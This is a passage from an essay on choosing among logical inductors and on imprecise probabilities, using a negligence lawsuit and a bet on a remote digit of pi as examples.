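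Reasoners who disagree about a question could give more weight to the traders that do better on other mathematical questions. This makes sense if success on those questions carries over to the disputed one. It may not carry over to beliefs about logical correlations, which matter when two programs decide whether to cooperate. Each program may estimate how likely the other is to cooperate if it cooperates itself. If it then defects, it can never check that estimate. Similarly, no calculation can settle whether Fermat's Last Theorem would be true if the second digit of pi were a 9.

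Two reasoners with different heuristics, or rough methods learned from experience, can therefore become equally good at predicting real mathematics and still disagree about these correlations. For example, Alice may decide not to make a commitment because her heuristics predict that Bob would respond badly, while Bob's heuristics predict that he would cooperate. Since she never makes it, neither learns from the mistake. Talking may not help, because Bob has to use his heuristics to work out what Alice's words imply about her behaviour. They could occasionally act at random to test their predictions, but a random defection might end successful cooperation.

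### Accepting more than one answer

Perhaps we do not need to choose a single procedure. A permissivist can say that any acceptable procedure will do. This is reasonable for repeated questions whose answers become known, because learning the answers brings the procedures' probabilities closer together. Alternatively, a reasoner's belief could be a range of probabilities that includes those given by all the acceptable procedures.

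If every logical inductor counts as acceptable, the ranges of probabilities for the consistency of PA and for the value of a remote digit of pi run from 0 to 1, which is too wide to be useful. To narrow these ranges, we would have to exclude some logical inductors, which again requires a rule for choosing among them.

Franklin recommends imprecise probabilities only where there is little evidence, but people sometimes have to decide in those cases. In T.N.T. Management v. Brooks, a case Franklin discusses, two vehicles on a straight road collided head-on, killing both drivers. There were no other witnesses and hardly any evidence of who had caused the crash. The wife of one driver sued, and the court had to decide whether the other driver had probably been negligent.

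Suppose a woman sues the other driver after a crash in which her husband was driving. There is a 40% chance that only her husband was negligent, a 40% chance that only the other driver was, and a 20% chance that both were. The probability that the other driver was negligent is then 60%, which is more than half, so she wins. Now suppose we keep the 20% chance that both were negligent, but say only that the chance that the other driver alone was negligent is between 20% and 60%. The probability that the other driver was negligent is then between 40% and 80%. This range includes values on both sides of one half, so the court cannot use it to decide the case.

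The same problem arises if someone has a single chance to buy a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7. She should refuse if her probability is 0.1 and accept if it is 0.999, so she cannot decide from a range that includes both values. If she could buy a thousand such tickets for digits that soon became known, she could learn from her losses. With only one ticket, her decision depends on which acceptable procedure she happens to use, or on an extra rule for deciding with a range. One such rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. If her range runs from 0 to 1, she would refuse the ticket under this rule even at a price of one cent, although it is worth ten cents by the usual estimate of one in ten.
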